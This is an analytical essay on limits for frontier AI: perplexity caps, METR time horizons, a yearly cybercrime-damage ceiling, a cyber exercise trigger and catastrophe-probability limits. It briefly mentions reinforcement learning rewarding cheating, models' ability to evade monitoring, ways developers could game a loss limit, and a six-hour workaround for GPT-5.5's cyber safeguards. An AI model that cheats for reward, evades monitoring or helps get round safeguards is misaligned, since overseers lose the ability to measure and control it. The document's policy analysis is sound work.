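After pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, OpenAI measures a model's loss on the company's own unpublished code. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 when OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematical problems, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). If the losses were calculated with natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1.

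Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be. He proposes that developers agree on common limits, "based on perplexity and other measurements", and not cross the first limit until they can understand and monitor AI behavior well enough to meet a concrete milestone. His proposal, which Davidmanheim (2026) quotes at length in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, doesn't specify the limit or the milestone.

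Perplexity has advantages for a regulator. It is a single number that developers already calculate, and it is available before the later stages of training begin. It has also kept falling while models' scores approached the maximum on one benchmark after another.

### Anthropic's reply

On December 4, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published his company's loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit: it misses much of what makes models capable, developers could manipulate it, and a cap on it would push them toward another kind of training.

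Developers follow pretraining with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for outputs that score well. This can greatly improve a model's abilities without changing its pretraining loss. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the reply, lists Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
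| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

An agreement not to go below a loss of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's pretraining loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. A perplexity limit would have missed most of the company's progress in those years. It would be more useful now, because the loss has fallen quickly since GPT-5.3.

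Rules based on computing power have a similar gap. Epoch AI notes that they often leave out newer training methods that use a lot of computing power and add to a model's abilities.

Companies could also game a limit on perplexity. They normally want high scores, but a capability limit gives them a reason to make a model look worse. In an extreme example from Larsen, Lifland and Westover's *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (2026), a model that never outputs the letter Z could still be extremely useful, but its perplexity would be infinite on any text containing a Z.

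More subtly, a developer could make the model reserve 5 percent of its probability at every step for a nonsense token. Each real token would then get 95 percent of its former probability, raising the loss by −ln(0.95) ≈ 0.05. A model with a loss of 0.68 would appear to have a loss of 0.73 and so satisfy a minimum loss of 0.70, and the developer could remove the nonsense token afterward. Larsen and colleagues think competent auditors with access to the training code and data would catch the worst cases. But they warn that gaming could be hard to distinguish from ordinary research, for example if a company began training its models to predict several tokens at once.

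Even when two companies report their scores honestly, the scores are hard to compare, because each company measures loss on its own code and Anthropic's models split text into more tokens than OpenAI's. Suppose two models predict a line of code equally well, each with a total loss of 12. A model that splits the line into 10 tokens has a loss of 1.2 per token, and one that splits it into 15 has a loss of 0.8. This flaw is the easiest to fix, because a regulator could divide the total loss by the number of characters and test every model on the same secret text.

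Kaplan's last objection is the most serious for a government, because the limit could increase the danger. A company that could no longer improve pretraining would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he warns "may be a more dangerous path". Reinforcement learning rewards whatever scores well, which can include cheating. Larsen and colleagues find it plausible that today's pretrained models are already good enough for reinforcement learning to turn one into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build smarter systems despite the limit.

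Larsen and colleagues also worry that companies would save up research while the cap was in force. If better methods each year halved the computing power needed for a given result, a company could get four times as much from the same chips when a two-year cap ended. Someone could also steal the methods in the meantime. Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal as a start, since even a temporary delay would give more time and developers could add other limits later.

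Pachocki acknowledges that perplexity doesn't cover later training, and he never proposed using it alone. Kaplan wants to combine several measures, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring and the speed-up of AI research. Perplexity might be most useful to a government as an early warning. A sharp fall after pretraining could trigger a full set of capability tests before the developer went further.

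### When the tests run out

A capability limit needs a test that the best models still partly fail. Researchers call a test saturated when the best models score close to the maximum possible score. MMLU, a set of exam questions, became saturated within about five years. GPT-3 scored 43.9 percent in 2020, GPT-4 had reached 86.4 percent by 2023 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2 percent in 2025, according to Understanding AI. About 6.5 percent of the questions contain errors, so a model that answers correctly can't get much above 93 percent. A legal threshold of 90 percent would have looked demanding in 2020, but by 2025 it would have covered ordinary commercial models without showing which were dangerous.

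METR tried to avoid this by measuring time instead of a percentage. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon as how long a human expert takes on tasks that the model is expected to complete half the time. METR pays professionals to attempt tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to the model. It then fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the human time. A two-hour horizon refers to two hours of human work, which the model usually finishes much sooner.

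A set of tasks can measure a model's time horizon only up to a certain length. METR enlarged its set in January 2026, and a METR (2026) progress report soon described it as "nearly saturated". In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. If a model completes almost every task, there are too few failures to fit the curve used to estimate its horizon, which could be 30 hours or 300.

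In November, METR added longer and harder tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models have horizons of up to 27 hours, doubling about every 3.6 months. At that pace, models would reach 100 hours in about seven months. To prepare for that, METR would need people to spend 100 hours or more on each new task. Three attempts at each of 50 such tasks would take 15,000 hours, or more than seven years of one person's full-time work.

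Existing measurements of time horizons are also too uncertain for a strict legal limit. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalyzed METR's data and found that a systematic error in the human completion times could change a horizon by a factor of 2.3, so a measured horizon of 16 hours could be anything from 7 to 37 hours. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. A limit on the speed of progress, like the one Anterola and colleagues propose, would therefore be easier to defend than a limit on the horizon itself.

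Equal multiples of task length aren't equally hard for a model to achieve. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty barely rises between tasks of two and 30 minutes. Going from three minutes to 30 is much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. A sudden jump in a model's measured time horizon may partly reflect which tasks METR happened to include.

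Models still struggle with some work that depends on judgment. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Tests of this kind will probably stay useful for longer, but people have to grade them, so they cost more and their results are easier to dispute.

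A saturated test can no longer show that a model is safely below a threshold. The regulator must then either treat the model as if it had crossed the threshold, as OpenAI did with GPT-5, or rely on expert opinion until a harder test exists. Either choice is reasonable for a while, but a law that sets a fixed score should specify which one applies and require regular updates.

### Capable models with few users, weak models with many

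Suppose a company gives a very capable model to 200 vetted researchers, each with a one-in-10,000 chance per year of causing some serious harm with it. The expected number of harms is 0.02 a year. A much weaker model has 100 million users, each with a one-in-a-million chance per year, so the expected number is 100 a year. A capability limit would flag the first model and miss the second, even though the second is expected to cause 5,000 times as many harms.

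Anterola and colleagues used illustrative inputs to estimate the cyber damage from a single AI model under different release conditions. Their estimate was about 200 times as high with public access as with vetted access, although the model's capability was the same.

Many harms that have already happened didn't require an especially capable model. Voice cloning scams need a convincing imitation and a list of phone numbers, and a chatbot that encourages a delusion doesn't need to be good at science. A capability threshold low enough to cover these systems would also cover nearly every useful model. Regulators would do better to limit those harms by capping quantities such as the rate of bad replies.

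False alarms matter less if crossing the threshold triggers a review rather than an automatic ban. A regulator could ask who will have access, test the safeguards and allow a limited release if they work. For open-weight models, the regulator should give more weight to the capability itself, because nobody can withdraw the model after release.

Restricting outside access to a model does little to limit automated AI research, because the company doing the research uses its own model. A model that is never released could still speed up the development of its successors. A government would therefore have to apply this threshold to internal use and measure models before their release, which requires access to the company's unreleased systems.

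## A ceiling on expected damage from cybercrime

A government could limit a model's expected harm, which is the number of attempted attacks multiplied by their chance of success and by the damage each success causes. Unlike a capability limit, this accounts for how many people use the model and how much damage they do with it. Cybercrime suits this approach because attacks are common and most of the damage is financial. In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues estimated how much cybercrime damage a single AI model would add each year. Their method shows which facts a regulator would need, but most of its inputs are guesses.

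One reason to want a common unit is that AI companies describe dangerous cyber ability in different ways. OpenAI's "High" level covers a model that can automate either whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets" or the discovery and use of important software flaws. Google DeepMind's threshold is based on results, and covers a model that gives enough help with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, found equally loose wording at other companies. Amazon refers to "material uplift" for a moderately skilled attacker and Microsoft to "meaningful uplift" for a less skilled one, while xAI had no cyber threshold and relied on a "basic refusal policy".

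Two models with similar abilities can therefore get different treatment. In April 2026, OpenAI classed GPT-5.5 as High, which led it to add safeguards and a program for vetted users. Anterola and colleagues think Claude Mythos Preview also met OpenAI's definition. Anthropic had no cyber threshold but chose to restrict access to the model anyway.

### Adding up the damage

The estimate divides cybercrime into ten types and compares a world with the AI model to one without it. The added damage is:

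Δ*H* = Σ (*N*₁*p*₁*h*₁ − *N*₀*p*₀*h*₀)

Here *N* is the number of attempts a year, *p* the chance that an attempt succeeds, and *h* the average damage when it does. The subscript 1 means with the AI model, 0 means without it, and the sum runs over the ten types.

In practice, Anterola and colleagues count only the extra attempts that AI makes possible. For password theft, they assume 80 million attempts a year without AI. They then assume that a model as capable as Mythos Preview, if open to the public, would add 20 percent more attempts, of which 12 percent would succeed at a cost of $10,000 each:

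80,000,000 × 0.20 × 0.12 × $10,000 = $19.2 billion a year

The same calculation for all ten types gives $67.9 billion:

| Type of crime | Extra attempts a year | Chance of success | Damage per success | Added damage a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Password theft and account takeover | 16 million | 12% | $10,000 | $19.2 billion |
| Simple malware | 3 million | 12% | $20,000 | $7.2 billion |
| Business email fraud | 300,000 | 20% | $250,000 | $15.0 billion |
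| Ransomware against smaller firms | 50,000 | 30% | $550,000 | $8.25 billion |
| Ransomware and network takeover at large firms | 5,000 | 60% | $4 million | $12.0 billion |
| Data theft and extortion at large firms | 2,500 | 60% | $4 million | $6.0 billion |
| Four kinds of elite attack | About 160 | 1% or less | $50 million to $10 billion | $0.25 billion |

(Ransomware is software that blocks access to a victim's computers until the victim pays.)

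Most of the total comes from petty crime on a huge scale. This is an assumption rather than a finding, because Anterola and colleagues chose the number of existing attacks, their success rates and their costs so that the damage without AI would total $500 billion. They acknowledge this and describe the inputs as illustrative. If one row proved too high, another would have to rise to keep the same total.

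Counting only extra attempts also assumes that AI attracts new criminals without helping existing ones succeed more often, which seems odd. If existing criminals also reached the success rates in the first six rows, the full formula would give about $164 billion instead of $67.9 billion.

### Where the $500 billion comes from

*Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026) provides the starting figure, an estimate that cybercrime costs about $500 billion a year, with a 90 percent confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. The total includes $200 billion in losses to individuals, $200 billion in losses and repair costs to businesses and other organizations, and $100 billion in spending on defense. The paper also reviews 27 other estimates, which range from tens of billions of dollars a year to tens of trillions.

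The business figure starts with a UK government survey of 2,180 firms. In one year, 43 percent had a security breach or attack, 16 percent of those suffered harm, and the worst incident at each harmed firm cost £8,260 on average. This comes to about $726 per firm across the whole sample. Lukosiute and colleagues multiply this by three to allow for each firm's other incidents, then scale the result up to the British economy and to the world.

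The factor of three is a judgment. A factor of one would mean that only the worst incident did any damage, which gives a worldwide total of about $60 billion. A factor of 20 would mean that all of an average victim's roughly 20 attacks were equally bad, which gives about $1.2 trillion.

The figure for individuals is also sensitive to the share of cybercrime that the underlying survey is assumed to cover. That survey, of about 10,000 American adults in 2020, found average losses of $49 a person from six types of crime. If those six types make up 30 percent of cybercrime against individuals, the global total is about $210 billion. But Lukosiute and colleagues also report that the share had fallen to 14 percent by 2024, which would raise the total to about $450 billion.

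Losses that victims report to the authorities are much smaller. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) records $20.9 billion for 2025, up from $16.6 billion for 2024. These are mostly American losses, and a former head of the FBI's complaint center said in 2018 that 10 to 12 percent of victims filed a complaint. Multiplying the 2024 figure by ten to account for unreported crime, and by 3.8 because the world economy is 3.8 times the size of America's, gives $631 billion. If 90 percent of losses reached the FBI, the same method would give about $70 billion.

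So $500 billion is a reasonable central guess, but it doesn't fit the formula very well. A fifth of it is spending on defense, which no successful attack causes directly, yet Anterola and colleagues divide the full amount among successful attacks. Excluding defense spending would lower their estimate for a public model from $67.9 billion to about $54 billion.

### Getting below $1 billion

A model's release condition, meaning who can use it and how, changes the estimate far more than the defense spending does. Anterola and colleagues multiply the damage from public access by a figure for each release condition:

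| Release condition | Damage relative to public access | Added damage a year | With a baseline of $100 billion to $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | 200% | $135.8 billion | $27.2 billion to $271.6 billion |
| Public access | 100% | $67.9 billion | $13.6 billion to $135.8 billion |
| Public access with safety filters | 58% | $39.3 billion | $7.9 billion to $78.7 billion |
| Vetted users only | 0.5% | $0.32 billion | $0.06 billion to $0.63 billion |
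| Internal use only | Close to 0% | Under $0.01 billion | Under $0.01 billion |

They compare these figures with $1 billion, which they borrow from California's legal definition of a catastrophe. The largest share of public-access damage that would stay within that limit is:

$1 billion / $67.9 billion ≈ 1.5%

A company would have to prevent 98.5 percent of the damage that public access would cause. The share of damage it could allow depends on the annual cost of cybercrime, and ranges from 7.4 percent if that cost is $100 billion to 0.7 percent if it is $1 trillion.

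Public access would exceed the ceiling by a wide margin with any of these baselines. Whether vetted access would stay under it is much less certain. The estimate assumes that vetting prevents 99.5 percent of the damage, only one percentage point more than the ceiling requires. It also assumes that checks would stop nearly all low-skilled criminals but that government spies could often pose as legitimate customers. Nobody has measured either rate across the industry. To do so, an auditor would need to know how often identity checks accept false applicants, how often criminals take over real accounts and how often misuse escapes the company's monitoring.

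The 58 percent figure for safety filters has no better support. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the UK's AI Security Institute took six hours to develop a way around GPT-5.5's safeguards that worked on every malicious cyber request it tried. However, OpenAI then updated the safeguards.

Restricting one model may also help only temporarily. UK AISI found that open-weight models lagged the frontier in cyber ability by six to ten months in 2025 and that the gap had since narrowed. It couldn't say whether open-weight models would match the latest jumps as quickly. Once one catches up, vetting the restricted model's users no longer keeps those abilities from criminals.

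The choice of ceiling matters as much as any of these percentages. Lukosiute and colleagues point out that OpenAI's framework puts severe harm at "hundreds of billions" of dollars. The $67.9 billion estimate for public access would fall within a limit of $100 billion.

### A yearly total and a single disaster

California's $1 billion applies to a single incident, while the $67.9 billion is a total for a year. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge the difference and use the legal figure only as a rough reference point. But the difference is very large. In their table, password theft adds 1.92 million successful attacks a year, each causing far less than $1 billion in damage.

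Only two of the ten types, the disruption of critical infrastructure and the compromise of systems on a national scale, have an average cost above $1 billion. The estimate assumes that AI adds 1.2 attempts a year at the first, with a 0.2 percent chance of success, and 0.24 attempts at the second, with a 0.1 percent chance:

1.2 × 0.002 + 0.24 × 0.001 ≈ 0.0026 a year

That is about one such disaster every 380 years. The same AI model would exceed a yearly limit of $1 billion 68 times over and yet almost never cause a billion-dollar incident. (Some supply-chain attacks, which average $500 million, would also pass $1 billion, so the true figure implied by these assumptions is somewhat higher.)

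The estimate may be too optimistic about large attacks. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, a 2026 study from the research organization GovAI, considers worms, malicious programs that spread by themselves. It concludes that if AI let a quarter of moderately skilled attackers develop the most powerful tools for spreading worms, those that damage data could plausibly add billions of dollars a year in losses. Much of that loss could come from one or two events. The WannaCry worm of 2017 cost up to $10 billion by the higher estimates.

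A government should decide which harm it wants to limit before setting a ceiling. A yearly ceiling would cover fraud and ordinary ransomware, which cause most of the damage. It would work poorly for rare disasters, because a change in the number of scams could easily outweigh a change in disaster risk.

### Would ordinary software pass?

Cybercrime is so costly that almost any useful technology could breach a fixed limit on added damage. A 0.2 percent increase in a $500 billion cost is $1 billion. *Is cybercrime really costing trillions per year?*, a forum post, notes that if cybercrime costs more than $1 trillion a year, anything that makes criminals 1 percent more productive adds over $10 billion. It raises the question of whether that would justify banning meaningful improvements to software. Faster laptops and better translation programs presumably help criminals too, but nobody proposes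 a damage ceiling for them.

The estimate could count benefits as well as harm. Security teams use AI to find and repair flaws before criminals exploit them, but Anterola and colleagues set this benefit to zero in their main estimate. They then test what happens if defenders' AI cancels some of the added damage from the first four types in the table. Even if all the added damage from those four types were cancelled, $18.25 billion would remain.

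This test understates how much AI would help defenders because it counts only the extra attacks they stop. They would also use AI against existing attacks, and a 14 percent cut in the current $500 billion of damage would by itself offset the entire $67.9 billion.

A ceiling on net damage would be fairer to useful models, but the benefits and the harm may fall on different people. Lukosiute and colleagues note that large companies and rich countries do most of the spending on security. A bank could save millions while a small clinic suffered more attacks, and the net figure could still improve. A regulator could set separate limits for groups such as small businesses and hospitals, though it would then need loss figures for each group.

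### One completed exercise

Anterola and colleagues recommend enforcing a capability threshold rather than the dollar figure. A model would need stronger safeguards once it can complete a simulated attack on a company's network from beginning to end. UK AISI built the simulation, which it calls The Last Ones. The model must complete 32 steps to reach a protected database. Testers group these steps into nine milestones, according to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation (2026)*. Each attempt may use up to 100 million tokens.

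| Model | Released | Average steps completed | Full completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 1.7, with 10 million tokens | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 11 | 0 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | About 11 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 22 | 2 of 10 (OpenAI), 3 of 10 (UK AISI) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 22 | 3 of 10, then 6 of 10 |

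UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the second Mythos Preview result came from a newer version of the model. That version was also the first to complete the institute's other network exercise, succeeding in three of ten attempts. With so few attempts, chance could explain the rise from three to six between the two Mythos Preview results, but a rule would still have to require a new test when a company updates a model without changing its name.

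Anterola and colleagues try to stop the verdict from depending on one lucky run. They would test whether the lower confidence bound on the completion rate is above zero, using the exact method of Clopper and Pearson. The lower bound is the true rate at which a result at least as good would occur only 2.5 percent of the time. For one completion in *n* attempts, it is the value of *p* that satisfies:

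1 − (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.025

*p* = 1 − 0.975^(1/*n*)

With one completion in ten attempts, the bound *p* is about 0.25 percent, and it stays above zero however many attempts are made. With no completions, it is exactly zero. The rule therefore requires only one completion, and the confidence bound adds no protection against a lucky run.

One completion proves that a model can finish the exercise, but whether a model that rarely finishes triggers the rule depends on how often someone tests it. A model with a true completion rate of 1 percent has about a 10 percent chance of triggering the rule in ten attempts and a 63 percent chance in 100. A more dangerous model can also fail to trigger the rule, since one that succeeds 20 percent of the time has an 11 percent chance of failing all ten attempts.

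Ten failures in a row are also weak evidence that a model is safe. The proposal lists completion rates below 5 percent for three models that never succeeded, but ten failures are compatible with a true rate as high as 26 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Showing that the rate was below 5 percent would take 59 failures in a row.

A better rule would require the lower bound to exceed some meaningful level, such as 5 percent. A model would meet that threshold with three completions in ten attempts or seven in 50. GPT-5.5 would meet it on UK AISI's result but not on OpenAI's, which is a good reason to require 50 attempts. With 50 attempts, a model that succeeded 30 percent of the time would almost certainly trigger the rule.

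The fixed computing budget is sensible because scores rise with the number of tokens. One study found gains of up to 59 percent between 10 million and 100 million tokens. But UK AISI thinks performance would probably keep improving beyond 100 million, and a well-funded gang could use more. A regulator could also test at a much larger budget to see how much higher the scores go.

### What the exercise leaves out

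The simulated network has no security staff trying to stop the attack, and the model starts with access to it, so a 60 percent completion rate doesn't mean that 60 percent of attacks on real companies would succeed. Yet Anterola and colleagues use that figure for attacks on large firms in their damage estimate. When they instead multiply the chances of success at each stage of an attack, they get 8.4 percent, about a seventh as much. They don't resolve the difference between the two figures.

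Using 8.4 percent makes little difference to the total. The estimate for public access falls from $67.9 billion to about $52 billion. Even a model that never completed the exercise would add $49.9 billion on the same assumptions, because petty crime accounts for nearly all of that amount. A model could therefore stay below the trigger and still add about 50 times the expected damage that a $1 billion ceiling would allow. Anterola and colleagues say that the trigger doesn't depend on the dollar estimate, and they justify it by the change from models that never finished the exercise to models that sometimes do.

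That change has already happened, so the trigger may soon stop distinguishing between leading models. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes that Claude Mythos 5, released in June, did modestly better than Mythos Preview on cyber benchmarks. Anterola and colleagues plan for higher thresholds, including one for finding software flaws without help and one for breaking into well-defended networks. UK AISI is developing exercises with active defenders, and completing one would be much stronger evidence that a model is dangerous.

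### Better guesses

Some of the success rates in the proposal come from *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* by Barrett, Murray and colleagues (2025), who break an attack into stages and estimate the chance of passing each one. For one of their nine scenarios, ransomware against smaller firms, they also consulted a panel of human experts using the Delphi method, in which participants give estimates, see the group's answers and can then revise their own.

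One of their worked examples has ten criminal gangs, each making 200 attacks a year:

10 × 200 × 0.064 × $800,000 ≈ $102 million a year

Barrett and colleagues then check whether the numbers are plausible. Each gang would collect about $2.1 million in ransoms, or $210,000 for each of its ten members before costs. That is much more than the roughly $30,000 a year they assume a Russian cybersecurity professional earns, but less than a member of the LockBit gang allegedly extorted. If the calculation had implied $20 million per member, they would have known something was wrong.

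The same check raises doubts about the $500 billion breakdown. It assumes that, without AI, smaller firms would suffer 100,000 successful ransomware attacks a year. If each victim paid $165,000, the average ransom in Barrett and colleagues' example, the total would be $16.5 billion a year. Known ransom payments worldwide came to $813 million in 2024, about a twentieth of that.

The number of attacks may still be about right. The FBI received 3,611 ransomware complaints in 2025, and scaling them up the same way as its losses gives about 137,000 a year worldwide. The assumed damage of $550,000 per attack looks more doubtful, because the FBI's ransomware losses total only $32 million. The FBI warns that this total is artificially low because some victims report no loss amount, and it usually leaves out lost business and repairs as well. But the missing costs would have to be enormous to bring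 the average up to $550,000 per attack.

Jackson and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley propose Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of causes and effects with a probability attached to each link. Their advantage is that they can represent things that influence several stages of an attack at once. Suppose that half of all attackers are skilled and pass each of two stages 90 percent of the time, while the rest pass each stage 10 percent of the time. The average chance of passing either stage is 50 percent, so multiplying the averages gives 25 percent. The correct answer is:

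0.5 × 0.9² + 0.5 × 0.1² = 0.41

A network that included skill would get this right. It would also update its probabilities as evidence arrived. If an attacker passed the first stage, for example, the probability that the attacker was skilled would rise from 50 to 90 percent. Jackson and colleagues apply the approach to phishing, in which criminals trick people with fake messages, but they don't propose a ceiling.

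These networks still need numbers for every link. In their later workshop paper, Jackson and colleagues warn that large networks are hard to compute and that experts struggle to give well-calibrated probabilities. A more elaborate calculation can represent uncertainty better, but it can't replace missing data on how criminals use AI. Barrett and colleagues check their result against real incomes and payments, which is probably more useful to a regulator at this stage because anyone can repeat the check.

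### Tracing losses to one model

A government that set a ceiling on expected damage would eventually want to compare the estimate with what happened, but it couldn't do so using national statistics. Losses reported to the FBI grew by 21 to 64 percent a year from 2020 to 2025. The $67.9 billion estimate amounts to a 14 percent increase in global cybercrime, which could easily go unnoticed among changes of that size, and the 0.2 percent increase needed to reach the $1 billion ceiling would be undetectable.

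The FBI began counting complaints that mention AI in its report for 2025. It found 22,364, with losses of $893 million, about 4 percent of all reported losses. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports that investment scams accounted for $632 million of this and that the FBI thinks the AI figures may be too low. Victims often can't tell that a criminal used AI, let alone which company's model.

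Developers are better placed to find out whether an attack used their model because they can search their own logs. Jackson and colleagues describe two operations that Anthropic traced to its model, Claude, in 2025. In one, a criminal with limited technical skill used Claude to extort 17 organizations in a month, demanding up to $500,000. In the other, a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude for espionage, and AI carried out 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work.

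These cases show that a developer can sometimes link its model to particular victims, but such evidence is far from a yearly total of damage. If all 17 organizations had paid the maximum demand, the ransoms would have come to $8.5 million, so it would take about 118 such campaigns to reach $1 billion. The harm from the espionage is hard to express in dollars. In both cases, investigators would still have to estimate what the attackers could have done without Claude.

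If two companies offer equally capable models to the public, each model might be estimated to add $67.9 billion in damage, but together they wouldn't necessarily add twice that, because many criminals would use one or the other. A government that set a ceiling for each model would count the same crimes twice, while a single ceiling for the industry would leave companies arguing over their shares.

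Lukosiute and colleagues suggest that total losses no longer be used to detect AI's effect on cybercrime. They would instead track signs such as AI-generated code in malware, criminals' discussions of AI tools and changes in the jobs fraud operations hire for. A standing panel of experts would then judge whether AI had increased a given type of crime by, for instance, 20 percent. This would show whether AI in general was making cybercrime worse. To connect the increase to one company, the panel would also need that company's logs, and a developer has no logs of open-weight models that criminals run on their own computers.

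## A ceiling on the probability of a catastrophe

A limit on expected damage works poorly for rare disasters because fraud and other common crimes make up most of the total. A government could instead limit the probability of a disaster. For example, it might decide that AI may add no more than a one-in-a-million chance per year of an event that kills over 1,000 people. Regulators of aircraft and nuclear plants have used limits of this kind for decades. They can calculate the risk from failure data for individual parts, and enough planes and reactors are in use to reveal a badly wrong calculation. AI regulators have very little data for calculating the risk or for checking the result.

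### One failure in a billion flight hours

The strictest well-known limit comes from aviation. Under US guidance from 1988, the probability of a failure that would stop a plane from flying on and landing safely should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour (cited in Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, 2024).

Regulators worked this number out from the accident record. Airliners had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of the plane's own systems caused roughly a tenth of those. A new design therefore had to keep such accidents below one in ten million hours. Regulators then assumed that a plane has about 100 ways to fail catastrophically and gave each an equal share:

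1/1,000,000 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000,000

The limit applies to each type of failure, so the risk for the whole plane may be about 100 times higher than the limit. European guidance describes the figure of 100 as arbitrary.

A billion hours is about 114,000 years, so no manufacturer can test a plane for that long. Engineers instead draw a fault tree, a diagram that traces a disaster back to the combinations of broken parts that could cause it. Suppose a pilot needs at least one of three hydraulic systems to steer, and each fails once in 1,000 hours. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing all three in the same hour is (1/1,000)³, or one in a billion. Engineers can measure the one-in-1,000 rate on a test bench and check it against repair records.

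Analysts also have to look for single events that could break several parts at once. In 1989, an engine on United Airlines Flight 232 broke apart, and the debris disabled all three hydraulic systems. The crash killed 112 people. Multiplying the failure rates of the three systems would have made that loss of control look almost impossible.

Engineers can look up the failure rate of a hydraulic pump, but they can't do the same for a language model's parameters or test billions of them separately. They can measure how often the safeguards around the model fail, such as when a filter misses a dangerous request or an identity check accepts a false name. But these failures aren't independent, because a skilled attacker is more likely to get past both.

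### How nuclear regulators chose their numbers

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission started from the risks that people already faced. It decided in 1986 that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1 percent to a nearby resident's chance of dying in an accident. About five Americans in 10,000 died in accidents each year, so the goal works out to:

0.001 × 5/10,000 = 5 in 10 million per year

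A second goal applies the same 0.1 percent to deaths from cancer.

Nobody could verify such goals by counting deaths near a plant, so regulators also limit the probability of events inside it. *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* (Behrens and Özcan) reports that US operators must show that the chance of damage to the reactor core is below one in 10,000 per reactor-year, and the chance of a large radioactive release below one in a million. France's limit for core damage is ten times stricter than the American one.

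Operators show this with event trees, which start from a fault and follow what happens as each safeguard works or fails. To take invented numbers, a plant might lose outside power once in 20 years. If its backup generators then all fail one time in 1,000, and the crew fails to restore power in time on one of every five such occasions, the chance of core damage by this route is:

0.05 × 0.001 × 0.2 = 0.00001, or one in 100,000 per year

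Analysts add up all the routes they can think of and compare the total with the limit.

Calculations of how often reactors will suffer serious core damage can be checked roughly against experience, but no similar check exists for AI. The world's power reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years, and at least five have suffered serious core damage: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. That is 2.5 per 10,000 reactor-years, or two and a half times the American limit, although four of the five were in other countries and the accident at Three Mile Island happened before the limit was set. The calculations may well have been too optimistic, but experience suggests that they weren't wrong by a factor of 1,000.

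### Many deaths at once

Regulators often set separate limits for the risk to one person and the risk of a disaster that kills many. Koessler and colleagues find that many regulators limit individual risk to a one-in-a-million chance of death per year. British nuclear regulators consider a risk to a member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 per year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Between the two, the operator must reduce the risk until further safety measures would cost grossly more than they are worth.

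An individual limit caps each person's risk of death, whether people would die in separate small accidents or all at once. Suppose AI creates a one-in-a-million chance per year of killing everyone alive. Each person's risk of dying this way is also one in a million per year, so the technology would meet the usual individual limit, even though its expected toll is 8,000 deaths a year and its worst outcome is human extinction.

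Limits on societal risk cover this case by making the permitted frequency fall as the death toll rises. Regulators draw them as F-N curves, which plot the number of deaths *N* against the frequency *F* of accidents that kill at least that many people. A typical limit has the form:

*F*(*N*) ≤ *C* / *N*^*a*

Here *C* sets how strict the limit is overall, and *a* sets how quickly the permitted frequency falls as the death toll rises. If *a* is 1, a disaster with ten times as many deaths must be ten times rarer. If *a* is 2, as in Dutch guidance on industrial sites, it must be 100 times rarer.

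The UK's Health and Safety Executive regards an accident that kills 50 or more people at a major industrial site as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above one in 5,000 per year. Extending a curve from that point gives these limits, although the British regulator never intended the figure for events on this scale:

| Deaths in one event | Highest yearly probability if *a* = 1 | Highest yearly probability if *a* = 2 |
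|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 2 million |
| 1 million | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 2 trillion |
| 8 billion | 1 in 800 billion | 1 in 130 quintillion |

The choice of *a* is a moral one. If *a* is 1, a disaster that kills 1,000 people counts the same as 1,000 separate deaths. The case for a steeper curve is that a large enough disaster also destroys hospitals, governments and the means of recovery, and that extinction would rule out future generations. But a steeper curve could lead a government to spend more on preventing one unlikely disaster than it would need to save a larger number of people from ordinary accidents.

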